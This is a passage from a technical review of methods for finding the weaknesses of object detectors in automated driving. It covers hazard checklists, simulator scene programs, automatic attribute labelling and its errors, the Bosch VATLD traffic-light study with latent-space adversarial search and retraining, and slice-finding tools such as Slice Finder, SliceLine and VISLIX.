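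Next, Zendel and colleagues outlined the hazards in the images and ran six stereo algorithms. The share of wrong pixels was 1.05 to 2.23 times as high inside the outlines as in the images as a whole. Boxes of the same size in random places had about the same error as whole images, so area size does not explain the difference. The KITTI figures are less reliable because the laser scanner that supplied the correct distances also fails on shiny and very dark surfaces. Only 37% of the outlined pixels in KITTI had a correct value to compare with.

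These results support the checklist as a guide to what makes stereo matching hard. Software that matches points fails on a blank wall, but the wall may not affect a pedestrian detector, so engineers would have to repeat the test for detectors.

The checklist is also not a semantic space as it stands. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger treat all images with a given hazard, such as glare, as an equivalence class, but one image can contain both glare and a blank wall, so the classes overlap. Turning each of the 289 hazards into a yes-or-no attribute would give 2^289 cells, or about 10^87, nearly all of them empty in any dataset.

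### Scene programs

Engineers can also work in reverse, choosing a cell and having a simulator produce an image for it. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors* (Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2019) does this with SCENIC, a programming language for describing scenes. A SCENIC program gives each attribute a range of values and adds constraints, such as requiring another car to be visible and 5 to 20 metres away. The video game *Grand Theft Auto V* then renders the image.

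The attributes included 14 kinds of weather, 14 car models, paint colour, position, heading and time of day. Formally, this is again a product D₁ × … × Dₙ with constraints, but here a function g maps attribute values to images, instead of images being mapped to cells. Time and heading are continuous, so they must be divided into intervals to make the space finite.

Kim and colleagues trained a car detector, SqueezeDet, on 10,000 game images and wrote programs to generate images of four awkward traffic situations. They counted an image as correct if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, exceeded 0.8. If an image contains one car, a single spurious box makes the image fail. For each situation they generated 950 images, searched them for rules that predict success or failure, and checked the success rules on another 950. They tested each failure rule by adding it to the program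 and generating 500 new images. The table gives the rates before and after applying the best rule.

| Situation | Correct images | Incorrect images |
|---|---|---|
| Car across a traffic island | 65.3% → 89.4% | 34.7% → 87.2% |
| One car partly hides another | 72.3% → 82.3% | 27.7% → 44.9% |
| Three cars merge in low sun | 61.7% → 79.4% | 38.3% → 83.4% |
| Car cuts in, another crosses the centre line | 89.6% → 96.2% | 10.4% → 57.3% |

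In the first situation, the detector did well when the other car was more than about 11 metres away. It usually failed when the car was closer than 8.84 metres and of one particular model. Few engineers would have guessed that near cars were the problem. But the figures come from the best of four methods for finding rules, and in this situation the other three led to failure rates of 67% to 73%. Some rules are also hard to use. The failure rule for the last situation combines three car models with narrow ranges of paint colour, which does little to explain why the detector fails.

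The simulator also limited the list, because the team could vary only what they could control in the game. In the second situation, the game added pedestrians that the program had not specified, and the detector often mistook them for cars. The list had no attribute for these pedestrians, so the rules could not include them. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is why one of their rule-finding methods did worse there than in the other situations.

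### Where attribute values come from

In a simulator, the program sets the values, so they are exact for every attribute it controls. Recorded images need labels.

People can supply the labels, but it takes a lot of work. For *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026), three annotators labelled each of 503,875 images for 12 weather-related attributes, making more than 18 million judgements. Labels were decided by majority vote, and where all three annotators disagreed, the attribute was marked "Unknown" or dropped. This gives cleaner labels, but it probably also removes borderline scenes, such as drizzle at dusk, that a detector on the road still has to handle.

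Some attribute values can be computed from labels that a dataset already has. If annotators have marked which pixels belong to people, cars and zebra crossings, software can count the pedestrians or check for a crossing. These values can be ambiguous, since a small box around a person may mean that the person is far away or that a parked car hides most of them.

For the rest, developers increasingly use vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. The labelling system in *X-World* (2026) uses one to label weather, light, road surface and other properties of the whole scene. It gets labels for traffic signs and other road users from perception networks, and for the car's own behaviour from position data. If the perception network resembles the detector under test, both may miss the same pedestrian, who then will not appear in any cell.

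### How often automatic labels are wrong

*Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) tests weather labels on 800 frames from northern Europe, 100 for each condition by day and by night. The table gives the share that Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, labelled correctly. An answer of "fog" counted as correct for either kind of fog.

| Condition | Day | Night |
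|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
| Clear | 75% | 21% |

An engineer who used this model to collect foggy night scenes would miss 91 of the 100 frames with light fog. Some of the other errors may come from differences in what a label means. The model labelled 53 of the 200 clear frames as snow, and in 47 of those it also reported a snow-covered road. It may have applied the label to snow on the ground, while the dataset's label referred to the weather.

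Ünal and colleagues tested their 232 concepts with ten images each. With a plain list of concepts in the prompt, GPT-4o recognised 40% of them. When the team split the list among five specialised prompts with explicit reasoning steps, GPT-4o reached 73%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did equally well with the same prompts. They chose pictures that showed each concept clearly, mostly in daylight, so ordinary road images would probably be harder. Each picture had only one label, so they could not measure how often a model reported things that were not there. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

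In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues checked the labels that CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, gave to pedestrians. They inspected 60 samples per attribute in each of three datasets, after removing people who were too small in the image to judge. Precision ranged from 0.42 to 0.99 and recall from 0.23 to 0.98. On the street dataset Cityscapes, CLIP identified only 23% of the people in bright clothes, and only 65% of the people it labelled as wearing dark clothes were wearing them.

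Such errors can hide a weakness. Suppose a detector misses 30% of people in dark clothes and 10% of people in bright ones. With the Cityscapes precisions of 0.65 for "dark" and 0.85 for "bright", the miss rate is 0.65 × 30% + 0.35 × 10% = 23% for the group labelled dark and 0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 30% = 13% for the group labelled bright. The measured gap is therefore 10 percentage points, when the true gap is 20.

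Gannamaneni and colleagues work backwards from the observed rates to the true one. For dark clothes in this example:

(0.23 × 0.85 − 0.13 × 0.35) ÷ (0.65 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.30

If the two precisions add up to 1, the labels carry no information and the formula fails. The formula also assumes that the detector misses people equally often whether CLIP labels their clothes correctly or incorrectly. The team's experiments show that this is not always true, and a person in deep shadow may well be difficult for both CLIP and the detector.

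The correction still helped in a test on celebrity portraits with reliable labels. An image classifier failed to recognise 69% of women in hats as persons. The estimate based on CLIP's labels was 38% before the correction and 61% after it.

### Latent dimensions

An encoder is a network that compresses an image into a short series of numbers, its latent dimensions. Dividing the range of each number into intervals also creates a finite space. Eight numbers with ten intervals each give 100 million cells, and the encoder assigns every image to one of them. People don't have to agree on what "rainy" means, and the numbers may reflect differences nobody thought to list, such as the colour of a coat.

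The numbers have no names, so an engineer who learns that a detector fails when the fifth number exceeds 0.7 has to look at the images to find out what they share. The number may correspond to darkness, a mixture of darkness and distance, or something people have no word for. Until someone works this out, the engineer cannot write the condition into an operational design domain or send a car out to record more examples.

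Gannamaneni and colleagues had this problem with three methods that group images by such numbers. They found it hard to tell from sample images what distinguished the worst group. They concede that these methods could reveal weaknesses that a predefined list would miss. Researchers can also train an encoder to represent recognisable factors separately, as one team did for traffic lights, but a person still has to inspect the images and decide what each number stands for.

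## Visual analytics with learned attributes: the traffic-light study

A team at Bosch trained such an encoder for traffic lights and built it into a visual analytics system so that people could work out what the numbers meant. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical methods for AI safety, defines visual analytics as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". In practice, software condenses thousands of results into a display, an analyst notices an odd group and selects it, and the software computes what its members have in common. This lets the analyst follow up unexpected patterns, whereas a fixed chart of recall by weather can only reveal a problem with weather.

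Gou, Zou and colleagues (2020) developed the VATLD system over a year with four experts who test automated driving functions, two of whom also took part in the research. Bosch deployed the system on its testing platform, and the paper won a best paper award at the visualisation conference IEEE VIS in 2020. Detectors and image generators have improved much since then, but few studies document the whole process, from an unexplained weakness to a retrained detector, as fully.

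### The detector and its data

The experts chose the public Bosch Small Traffic Lights Dataset, which has 5,093 training images with 10,756 labelled lights and 8,334 test images with 13,486 lights. They supplied a compact detector that examines each image at several scales, proposes boxes at each location and scores each box as red, green, yellow, off or background. Its average precision on the test images was 0.478 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, compared with 0.41 in an earlier published result.

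Gou and colleagues then cut 10,683 usable traffic lights out of the training images, scaled each one to 64 by 64 pixels, and trained the encoder only on these crops.

### Compressing a light into 32 numbers

The encoder belongs to a type called a β-VAE, a variant of the variational autoencoder. It turns a picture o into 32 numbers, and a second network, the decoder, turns the numbers back into a picture õ. Training adjusts both networks to minimise a loss:

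L = ‖o − õ‖² + γ·|D − C| + μ·CE(y, ỹ) + ν·Σ ‖φₗ(o) − φₗ(õ)‖²

| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| ‖o − õ‖² | Differences in pixel values between the original and the reconstruction | 1 |
| \|D − C\| | Storing more or less information than a set budget C | γ = 100 |
| CE(y, ỹ) | A reconstruction in which a separate classifier does not recognise the right colour | μ = 4 |
| Σ ‖φₗ(o) − φₗ(õ)‖² | Differences in the features that the classifier's inner layers extract from the two pictures | ν = 1 |

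The second term is the one meant to make the numbers readable. For each of the 32 dimensions the encoder gives a mean m and a spread s, and the decoder receives a random value drawn from that range. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far these ranges depart from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. For one dimension it is

½ (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

If m = 0 and s = 1 for every picture, the value is zero and the dimension carries no information. If m = 1.5 and s = 0.1 for a particular light, the value is about 2.9. Gou and colleagues gradually raised the allowed total to C = 20, enough for about seven dimensions at that precision. The encoder can therefore store only a limited amount of information, and the best choice is whatever reduces the other three terms most.

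Burgess, Higgins and colleagues introduced this budget in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) and showed which attributes a model stores first. They trained a simplified model on pictures of white shapes and slowly raised C. Below 5, the model stored only the shape's position, because drawing a shape in the wrong place makes many pixels wrong. It added size at about 6, then shape and rotation. A traffic-light encoder would probably store colour and brightness early because they also affect many pixels. The difference between a round light and an arrow matters to a driver but changes few pixels, so the encoder could fail to store it.

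### Whether each number has one meaning

Burgess and colleagues call a representation disentangled if each number in it changes with one factor in the image, such as lighting, and hardly changes with the others. In one test, on pictures of a blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position, an ordinary variational autoencoder spread the two positions over four numbers, while a β-VAE used two. They think the budget encourages this separation because factors that differ in importance need different precision, which the encoder can most easily provide in separate numbers.

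But the images alone cannot guarantee that each number an encoder learns stores a single attribute. Suppose colour and darkness vary independently in the training pictures, each along a standard bell curve. One encoder stores colour in its first number and darkness in its second. Another stores their sum and difference, suitably scaled. The second pair of numbers is also independent and follows the same bell curves, and a decoder can draw exactly the same pictures from it. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved more generally that no method can tell such encoders apart without built-in assumptions about the model and the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found that settings and random starting values mattered more than the choice of method. They could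 not reliably pick out the well-separated models without labels.

Gou and colleagues write that the encoder learned colour variation from the data without explicit colour attributes, but the third term of their loss relies on a classifier trained on labels to recognise colours. That term ensures that the compression preserves colour, but it doesn't put colour in a dimension of its own, and the results suggest that colour was only partly separated. The experts read very low values of dimension 7 as bright red, values between −1 and 1 as ambiguous colour, and values just below 0, together with low values of dimension 28, as yellow. Dimension 4 was closer to a single attribute, darkness.

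### Searching for a change that hides the light

The 32 numbers also give the system a way to invent test cases. Conventional adversarial attacks alter individual pixels until a detector fails, often so slightly that people cannot see the change, and an engineer learns little from the result. Gou and colleagues instead changed the 32 numbers, so that a light might become darker or change colour. They call this semantic adversarial learning. For each light that the detector had found, the procedure is as follows:

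1. Encode the light as 32 numbers.
2. Make 512 copies of these numbers with random noise added, decode each copy into a picture, blend it into the original scene and record the detector's confidence.
3. Estimate from these 512 results how each number affects the confidence.
4. Change all the numbers in small steps in the direction that lowers the confidence, testing a new picture after each step.
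5. Stop when the confidence falls below 0.5, or after 500 steps.

The estimate in step 3 is

∇ = (1 / Kδ) · Σ σₖ fₖ

where K is 512, δ = 0.5 sets the size of the noise, σₖ is the noise added to copy k, and fₖ is that copy's confidence relative to the average, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If darker copies tend to score below average, the estimate for darkness is negative, and the search makes the light darker. The method needs only the detector's outputs, so it works on a detector whose internal workings are secret. The price is computing time: step 2 alone took about 3.7 million detector runs for the 7,286 lights.

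No number may change by more than two standard deviations, a limit λ that should keep the pictures realistic. The size of the change gives each light a semantic robustness score:

robustness = (sum of the changes in all dimensions, in standard deviations) ÷ (λ × 32)

If the detector stops detecting a light after one number has changed by 1.5 standard deviations, another by 1 and the other thirty by 0.1 each, the changes add up to 5.5 and the light's score is 5.5 / 64, or about 0.09. A light that the detector still detects throughout the search scores 1. The detector's score is the average over all lights.

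Gou and colleagues describe the result as a minimal change, but the published algorithm estimates the direction of change only once per light and keeps to it. A smaller change in another direction might also make the detector miss the light, so the score can overstate the detector's robustness.

### What a 94% success rate means

In 6,830 of 7,286 cases (93.7%), the search found a change that made the detector miss the light. This percentage doesn't measure how often the detector would fail on the road, because nobody knows how often such altered lights occur. In Burton's scheme of safety evidence, such a search belongs with the analysis of triggering conditions and robustness, which is separate from direct measurement of the failure rate.

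Some of the 6,830 cases may also have little to do with colour or darkness. Encoding and decoding a picture blurs it, and blending it back into a scene can leave visible edges. The algorithm checks that the detector finds the original light, but not that it finds the unaltered reconstruction. If the reconstruction alone hides a light, the search stops almost at once and records a very low robustness. Gou and colleagues do not report how often this happened. They do put each light back in its original place, which avoids unsuitable surroundings. *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets* (2018) found signs that such surroundings did more harm than blending artefacts when objects were pasted into training images.

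The limit of two standard deviations still allows large changes, because it applies to each number separately and is measured from the light's own starting point. A light that is already unusually dark can therefore get much darker. If all 32 numbers follow standard bell curves, a typical light lies about 5.7 standard deviations from the centre of the space, while a change that uses the full allowance in every dimension covers 11.3. Newer test generators have a related problem. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) analysed a method that adds noise to an image's latent code in repeated rounds. On driving images, the method ran for nine rounds on average, by which point the code had more likely than not drifted outside the range the generator was built for.

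Searching in a latent space still tends to produce more realistic pictures than altering pixels, as *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes in its review of such methods. But Gou and colleagues don't report having people check that each altered picture still showed a recognisable traffic light. If a person couldn't recognise the light either, missing it is weak evidence of a fault in the detector.

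### What the experts saw

The main display is a tiled map that positions each light by the two combinations of its 32 numbers that vary most across the lights. The horizontal axis turned out to run from green to red and the vertical axis from dark to bright. Lights that land close together share a tile, which shows either a typical example or a colour representing the detector's confidence or robustness. The experts could circle a group of tiles, and the software ranked the 32 numbers by how well each one separated the selected lights from the rest.

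On the test images, the map showed that the detector did worse on red lights than on green ones. The far right of the map contained clear, bright red lights with low confidence scores, which puzzled the experts because these lights looked easy. Dimensions 7 and 13 ranked highest, and a comparison with the training images showed that very bright red lights were much rarer in the training set than in the test set. Using dimension 28, the experts found a separate cluster of yellow lights with low scores.

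The training set contained plenty of lights from the middle of the map, but the detector was unsure about them even in the training images. These lights were dark or ambiguous in colour. The search could also hide them with the smallest changes, and it tended to make lights look darker and more ambiguous in colour. In the original scenes, the experts found that the lights were far away, in the shadow of trees and buildings, or partly hidden.

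The experts also filtered for boxes that matched no labelled light. These included real lights that the labellers had missed, which the detector marked with high confidence, and pedestrian signs and the rear lights of cars, which it marked with medium confidence.

These findings are correlations. The bright red lights may also share a street, a time of day or a camera setting that the 32 numbers do not represent. To test whether scarcity was the cause, the experts had to add bright red lights to the training set and see whether the detector improved.

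### Retraining on what they found

The first remedy added 940 pictures, 475 of bright red lights and 465 of yellow ones. The experts took training lights from the weak areas and generated five variants of each, spacing the relevant numbers evenly across the range. This implies fewer than 100 original lights for each colour. The second remedy added 3,401 lights from the adversarial search. The third added those same lights and 1,242 more based on the dark, ambiguous ones. For these extra lights, the experts held dimensions 4 and 7 and three random dimensions fixed, so that the search had to hide lights in ways other than making them darker and less distinct.

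The table gives the average precision for each remedy, averaged over five training runs. The last column gives results on 3,402 altered lights held out for testing.

| Training data | All | Green | Yellow | Red | Altered lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.478 | 0.752 | 0.560 | 0.599 | 0.368 |
| + bright red and yellow | 0.493 | 0.748 | 0.582 | 0.643 | n/a |
| + adversarial lights | 0.504 | 0.732 | 0.682 | 0.600 | 0.528 |
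| + adversarial lights and guided extras | 0.518 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.599 | 0.564 |

Gou and colleagues conclude that the experts' insights improved accuracy and robustness. The overall figures support this, but the results vary by colour. Each figure in the "All" column equals the sum of the scores for the three colours divided by four, so it apparently includes the class "off" with a score of zero. It also gives yellow the same weight as red, although traffic lights are yellow for only a few seconds at a time. With the third remedy, the whole gain on real images came from yellow lights, whose score rose by 0.198, while green fell by 0.036 and red did not change.

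For a vehicle, missing a red light is probably the most dangerous of these errors. Adversarial training with the third remedy raised average precision on altered red lights from 0.527 to 0.724, but made no difference to real ones. Training on the far smaller set of bright red and yellow lights raised average precision on real red lights from 0.599 to 0.643. The spread between training runs was only 0.009, so this gain is unlikely to be chance. It is the best evidence in the study that the experts had correctly identified a cause. The first remedy's gain for yellow lights, 0.022, was smaller than the spread of 0.033 between runs.

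Even the result for red is probably somewhat too favourable. The experts discovered the shortage of bright red lights by studying the test images, then measured the improvement on the same images. The new images came from training data, but the experts used what they had learned from the test images to decide which ones to make. A third set of images, unused until the end, would have given a fairer result. The team also did not try adding 940 generated lights chosen at random, so some of the gain might come from extra variety of any kind.

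The extra lights generated with expert guidance improved the score on altered lights from 0.528 to 0.564, but they also made the adversarial set 37% larger. Without a comparison in which the search produced 1,242 more lights without expert guidance, it is also unclear whether the gain came from the experts' choices or simply from the larger number of pictures.

The altered test lights were not independent either. Gou and colleagues split the altered lights at random into a training half and a test half (they give the total here as 6,803, not 6,830). Both halves came from the original training images, so two lights from the same scene could easily end up in different halves. The guided extras may also include new versions of lights in the test half, since the team does not mention excluding them. The robustness gains therefore apply to more alterations of lights from the training images, made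 by the same decoder, and do not show how the detector would perform on new lights in new streets.

### Everything outside the crop

Gou and colleagues modelled only the light because, they argue, most detectors rely on local features to recognise an object. That simplification is reasonable, but one of their own findings, the false detection of a car's rear light as a traffic light, counts against it. The two lights differ largely in their location and surroundings, and none of the 32 numbers describes the street. The system can still show the false detection, but the ranked dimensions can explain it only by how the patch looks. The team leaves the driving scene for future work.

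Surroundings also matter more for some objects than for others. *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018) compared ordinary augmentation with pasting objects into suitable places. Suitable placement improved detection by more than 7% for buses, boats and birds but made little difference for people and chairs. The comparison did not include traffic lights.

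The search has the same limit. It can darken a light, but it cannot fill the street with fog, put the sun behind the signal or hang a red advertisement next to it. Gou and colleagues call the generated lights "out of distribution", yet the decoder has learned only from 10,683 training crops. It can combine their properties in new ways, perhaps badly, but it has no basis for drawing a signal covered in snow if none of the crops shows one. A learned list of attributes is therefore as fixed as a written one, but its limits come from the training crops and the information budget instead of from a committee.

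Gou and colleagues did not test whether experts outside the project would also see "ambiguous colour" in dimension 7, or whether a second encoder trained from different starting values would produce similar dimensions. The study's experts found the visual summary the most useful part, but some other displays, such as the maps of search directions, overwhelmed them.

### Why traffic lights suit the method

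A traffic light is rigid, has a standard shape and usually faces the camera. It fills most of its bounding box, so a crop contains little else. It varies mainly in colour and brightness, which dominate the pixels and which everyone can name. Darkening it does not change its label as long as it remains visible.

Hardly any of this is true of pedestrians. They walk, sit, bend over prams, wear patterned coats, carry umbrellas and disappear behind cars. Raising an arm changes far fewer pixels than changing the background, so an encoder with limited capacity might well leave out the arm and store the wall behind it. Its blurry reconstruction might no longer look like a person, in which case the adversarial search would not work.

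Research on disentangled representations since 2020 has not removed these difficulties. *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026) describes giving each factor its own dimension as effective on simple data but unsuitable for complex pictures such as paintings. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) says that most methods assume factors are independent, although factors in real scenes depend on each other, as when the apparent colour of hair changes with the light. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) adds that most earlier methods, like its own, assume that researchers already know which factors they want to separate. Engineers looking for a detector's unknown weaknesses do not have this information.

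### Pedestrians, lost cargo and whole scenes

A year later, Bosch extended the approach to less regular objects. In *Where Can We Help?*, He, Zou and colleagues (2021) studied models that label every pixel of an image, using pedestrians and lost cargo on the road as their two cases. Their encoder learned an object's position, size and aspect ratio relative to the surrounding scene, rather than its appearance. Their search then varied these learned properties to find weaknesses. They report that the findings helped improve the models in both cases. The method partly fills the gap left by the traffic-light system because it includes the scene, but none of the learned attributes can represent a pedestrian's dark coat, for example.

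Other teams have applied learned image generators to whole driving scenes. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes two such systems, STEEX and OCTET, which alter a scene to explain a driving model's decision. STEEX changes the scene's style but keeps its layout, and OCTET can also move the objects. Both rely on the user to choose which features may change. *SAFE* (2023) points out that the resulting image can then be far from the point where the decision flips, so it may overstate how much must change. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) starts from real driving images and searches nearby codes in a diffusion model, a generator that forms images by gradually removing noise. The search looks for plausible shadows and road textures that disrupt road-mapping software without changing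 the road layout.

In *AUTHENTICATION*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) reversed the traffic-light design. They kept the object, such as a white car, a truck or a drone, and steered a diffusion model towards generating new surroundings that would make a detector fail. Text prompts specified conditions such as fog, glare, snow or a dust storm. The detector failed on 6.58% of the generated images, which matches 5 of the 76 car images they analysed. The failures persisted when they changed the car's colour or the season to winter, which suggests that the failures did not depend on one accidental detail.

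A diffusion model can generate far more varied scenes than the 2020 decoder, but it doesn't give the analyst a short list of dimensions to rank. Zarei and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o to write captions from heat maps of the image regions that influenced the detector. One caption attributes a missed car to attention spread too widely over the road and landscape. When the Bosch experts found that bright red lights were rare in the training data, they could add more of them, but an engineer can't tell from this caption what kind of scene to collect.

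## Visual analytics that find groups of images where a detector fails

In the traffic-light study, experts found weak groups by looking at a map of the results. Slice-finding software searches for such groups automatically and gives the analyst a ranked list. A data slice is a group of images or detections that share attributes or appearance, such as all pedestrians at night. The software divides the test data into candidate slices, computes the detector's performance on each, and keeps those that are large enough and where performance is clearly worse than on the rest. The methods differ mainly in how much someone has to specify about the slices in advance.

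### Finding slices in a table

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure for tabular data. Its system, Slice Finder, defines a slice by a few conditions joined by "and", then compares that slice with the rest of the data. Suppose a test set contains 2,000 pedestrians labelled for light, clothing and rain, and the detector misses 200 of them, or 10%.

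| Slice | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate | Miss rate of the rest | t | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 600 | 96 | 16% | 7.4% | 5.2 | 0.27 |
| Dark clothes | 900 | 117 | 13% | 7.5% | 4.0 | 0.18 |
| Night, dark clothes | 250 | 65 | 26% | 7.7% | 6.4 | 0.50 |
| Night, dark clothes, rain | 12 | 4 | 33% | 9.9% | 1.7 | 0.60 |

The last two columns come from these formulas:

t = (μₛ − μᵣ) ÷ √(vₛ/nₛ + vᵣ/nᵣ)

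φ = √2 · (μₛ − μᵣ) ÷ √(vₛ + vᵣ)

Here μ is the miss rate, v is its variance μ(1 − μ), and n is the number of pedestrians, with s for the slice and r for the rest. The first formula is Welch's t-test, which shows how unlikely the difference in miss rates would be by chance. The second gives the effect size, which measures the difference regardless of the number of pedestrians. A slice has to pass both tests. The rainy slice has the highest miss rate, but with 12 pedestrians its t would have to reach about 1.8 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

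To keep descriptions simple, Slice Finder drops a slice if a version with fewer conditions also passes. With a minimum effect size of 0.4, it would report only "night, dark clothes". With a minimum of 0.2, "night" also passes and replaces it, even though the detector misses only 31 of the 350 people at night who wear other clothes, or 8.9%. An engineer who saw only the second result might record more night scenes without making sure they included dark coats. Slice Finder has a slider for the minimum effect size, so an analyst can compare the two results.

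### Why long searches produce false alarms

At the 5% level, a test flags a harmless slice about one time in 20. Chung and colleagues point out that with eight independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Nine attributes with two values each give 18 slices with one condition and 144 with two. Even if the detector had no weak slices, a search through these 162 would flag about eight on average.

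Video makes the problem worse, because the t-test treats consecutive frames of the same person as independent and so overstates the evidence.

Slice Finder limits false alarms with α-investing, which gives the search an allowance of error probability. Each test uses part of the allowance, and each discovery adds to it. *FreaAI* (2021), another method for tables, requires a minimum slice size and uses a hypergeometric test. In the example above, this test computes how often 250 pedestrians drawn at random would include 65 or more of the 200 missed ones, when such draws include 25 on average. Engineers can also test a flagged slice again on new images, but collecting them is expensive when the slice is rare.

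### Metadata and visual concepts

Slice Finder needs a table of attributes, which most image datasets lack. *SliceTeller* (Zhang, Ono and colleagues, 2022) presents an interactive system for models whose developers have such metadata. It shows each slice as a row in a matrix, with columns for its attributes, size and accuracy. It also estimates, before retraining, how prioritising certain slices would affect the others. Such an estimate would have been useful in the traffic-light study, where results improved for yellow lights but worsened for green ones. The team evaluated SliceTeller in three use cases, two of them from product development.

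*Slicing, Chatting, and Refining* (2024) introduces ConceptSlicer, which gets the metadata from the images. A segmentation model assigns every pixel to a class to check each image for predefined concepts such as buses and cars. The search then compares combinations such as "bus present, car absent". In *VISLIX*, Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that such concepts miss more complex situations, such as a car partly hidden by a tree. An image can contain both a car and a tree without either hiding the other.

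### Predefined dimensions with noisy labels

The method of Gannamaneni and colleagues starts from a list of attributes that safety experts might use in an operational design domain. CLIP labels each pedestrian, and a search algorithm called SliceLine ranks the slices by a score:

score = α · (eₛ − e) ÷ e − (1 − α) · (n − nₛ) ÷ nₛ

Here eₛ and e are the miss rates in the slice and the whole test set, nₛ and n are their sizes, and α is 0.95. The first term raises the score for a high miss rate, and the second lowers it for a small slice. In the example with 2,000 pedestrians, SliceLine would rank "night, dark clothes" first, with a score of 1.17. The less informative "night" scores 0.45, and the slice of 12 people scores −6.1.

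The team tested the search on an artificial table of 200,000 entries with nine two-valued attributes, in which they had planted weaknesses. About 30 of the 162 possible slices were weak. With accurate labels, the search found practically all of them. With very poor labels, it found only a few, but it found most of them once the team added results corrected for label errors. Adding these results also produced more false alarms, which the team considers acceptable for safety.

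Their results for a real pedestrian detector are harder to trust. On BDD100K, the detector missed 5.7% of the pedestrians on average. The worst slice, "not blurry, partly hidden", had a corrected miss rate of 22.1%, and "not blurry, dark clothes" had 21.0%. All five of the worst slices contained "not blurry", but when the team inspected a sample of pedestrians, this label was correct for only 48%, and "blurry" for 71%. The correction divides the observed gap in miss rates between the two groups by 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19, which makes any gap, including one due to chance, about five times as large. With only 60 inspected samples per label, the true precision of "not blurry" could easily be 0.42, which would make the factor nearly eight.

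It would also be odd for a detector to miss sharp pedestrians more often than blurred ones. The finding about partly hidden people is more credible because those labels came with the dataset.

Gannamaneni and colleagues searched only for missed pedestrians. To explain false detections the same way, they would need a list describing almost everything else in a street. They left out very small pedestrians because the labels would be unreliable and because small size would have dominated the search.

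### Clustering errors without a list

Other methods do not need a list of attributes. They turn each image into an embedding, a series of numbers from an encoder, and look for clusters with many errors. Gannamaneni and colleagues tried three of these methods on the classifier that failed to recognise people in hats. The worst cluster from one method, Domino, contained 64% of the missed portraits, so it probably combined several causes. One of Domino's descriptions of this cluster was "a photo of the vocalist person", which would not help an engineer decide what data to collect.

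For a detector, an embedding of the whole image is too coarse. A street scene may contain ten cars of which the detector misses one. VISLIX, which Yan and colleagues developed largely at Bosch, therefore creates a separate embedding for each detection or missed object:

1. Take the detector's box, or the labelled box for a missed object, together with a surrounding region twice its size.
2. Crop each region three times with slightly different edges, encode the crops with BLIP-2, a vision-language model, and average the results. Join the numbers for the object and its surroundings into one embedding.
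3. Use UMAP, a method that keeps similar items close together, to compress the embeddings of all errors to ten numbers.
4. Use HDBSCAN, a clustering method, to find dense groups of errors. It can handle groups of different density and leaves isolated errors out as noise.
5. Add correct detections that lie close to a group, and compute the group's precision and recall.

The area around a detection can show why an error happened. In one image, the car detector drew a box around three barrels, and the larger crop shows that they are in a motorcycle's sidecar.

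Slice Finder follows the usual order of defining a group, such as all people at night, and then counting the errors in it. In step 5, VISLIX instead starts with the errors and adds each correct detection that is closer to one of them than the errors typically are to each other. The slice's recall and precision therefore depend on this distance rule. Suppose a slice contains 20 missed cars and 10 false boxes. If 40 correct detections are close enough, recall is 40/60, or 67%, and precision is 40/50, or 80%. If only 10 are close enough, recall falls to 33% and precision to 50%.

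### From a cluster to an explanation

VISLIX uses two language models to describe each cluster of images. For each error, LLaVA, which can interpret images, answers set questions about the object, its surroundings, the weather, the light and anything blocking the view. GPT-3.5 generates follow-up questions for LLaVA based on the answers, for up to ten rounds, then writes an explanation of the error. To describe the whole slice, VISLIX selects the explanations closest to the average, which excludes outliers, and GPT-3.5 summarises them. The analyst can edit the summary, circle an area on a map of the errors to create a new slice, or search for errors with a typed description.

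Yan and colleagues asked six researchers and engineers who work on driver assistance and automated driving, none of them coauthors, to try the system. Each examined two detectors for thirty minutes and rated the explanations for two others. The detectors were from the Fast R-CNN family, and the images were everyday photographs from the PASCAL dataset.

| Detector | Mean average precision | False detections | Missed objects | Slices |
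|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.867 | 165 | 64 | 7 |
| Car | 0.756 | 186 | 209 | 13 |
| Chair | 0.478 | 481 | 530 | 15 |
| Person | 0.754 | 2,066 | 808 | 24 |

The 13 slices for the car detector included errors at airports, where the detector mistook trucks and aeroplanes for cars, and errors near motorcycles, where its precision was 0.12. Two other slices showed cars at exhibitions and similar places, typically with the bonnet open. The experts also found labelling mistakes, including real cars the labeller had missed.

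One expert suspected that snow made cars harder to detect and searched for "Car in the snow weather". The resulting slice had five false detections, eight missed cars, a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27. These figures imply only three correct detections. The search began with errors whose explanations resembled the query, not with all the cars in snow, so the low recall is weak evidence that snow caused the problem.

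### Invented causes and small objects

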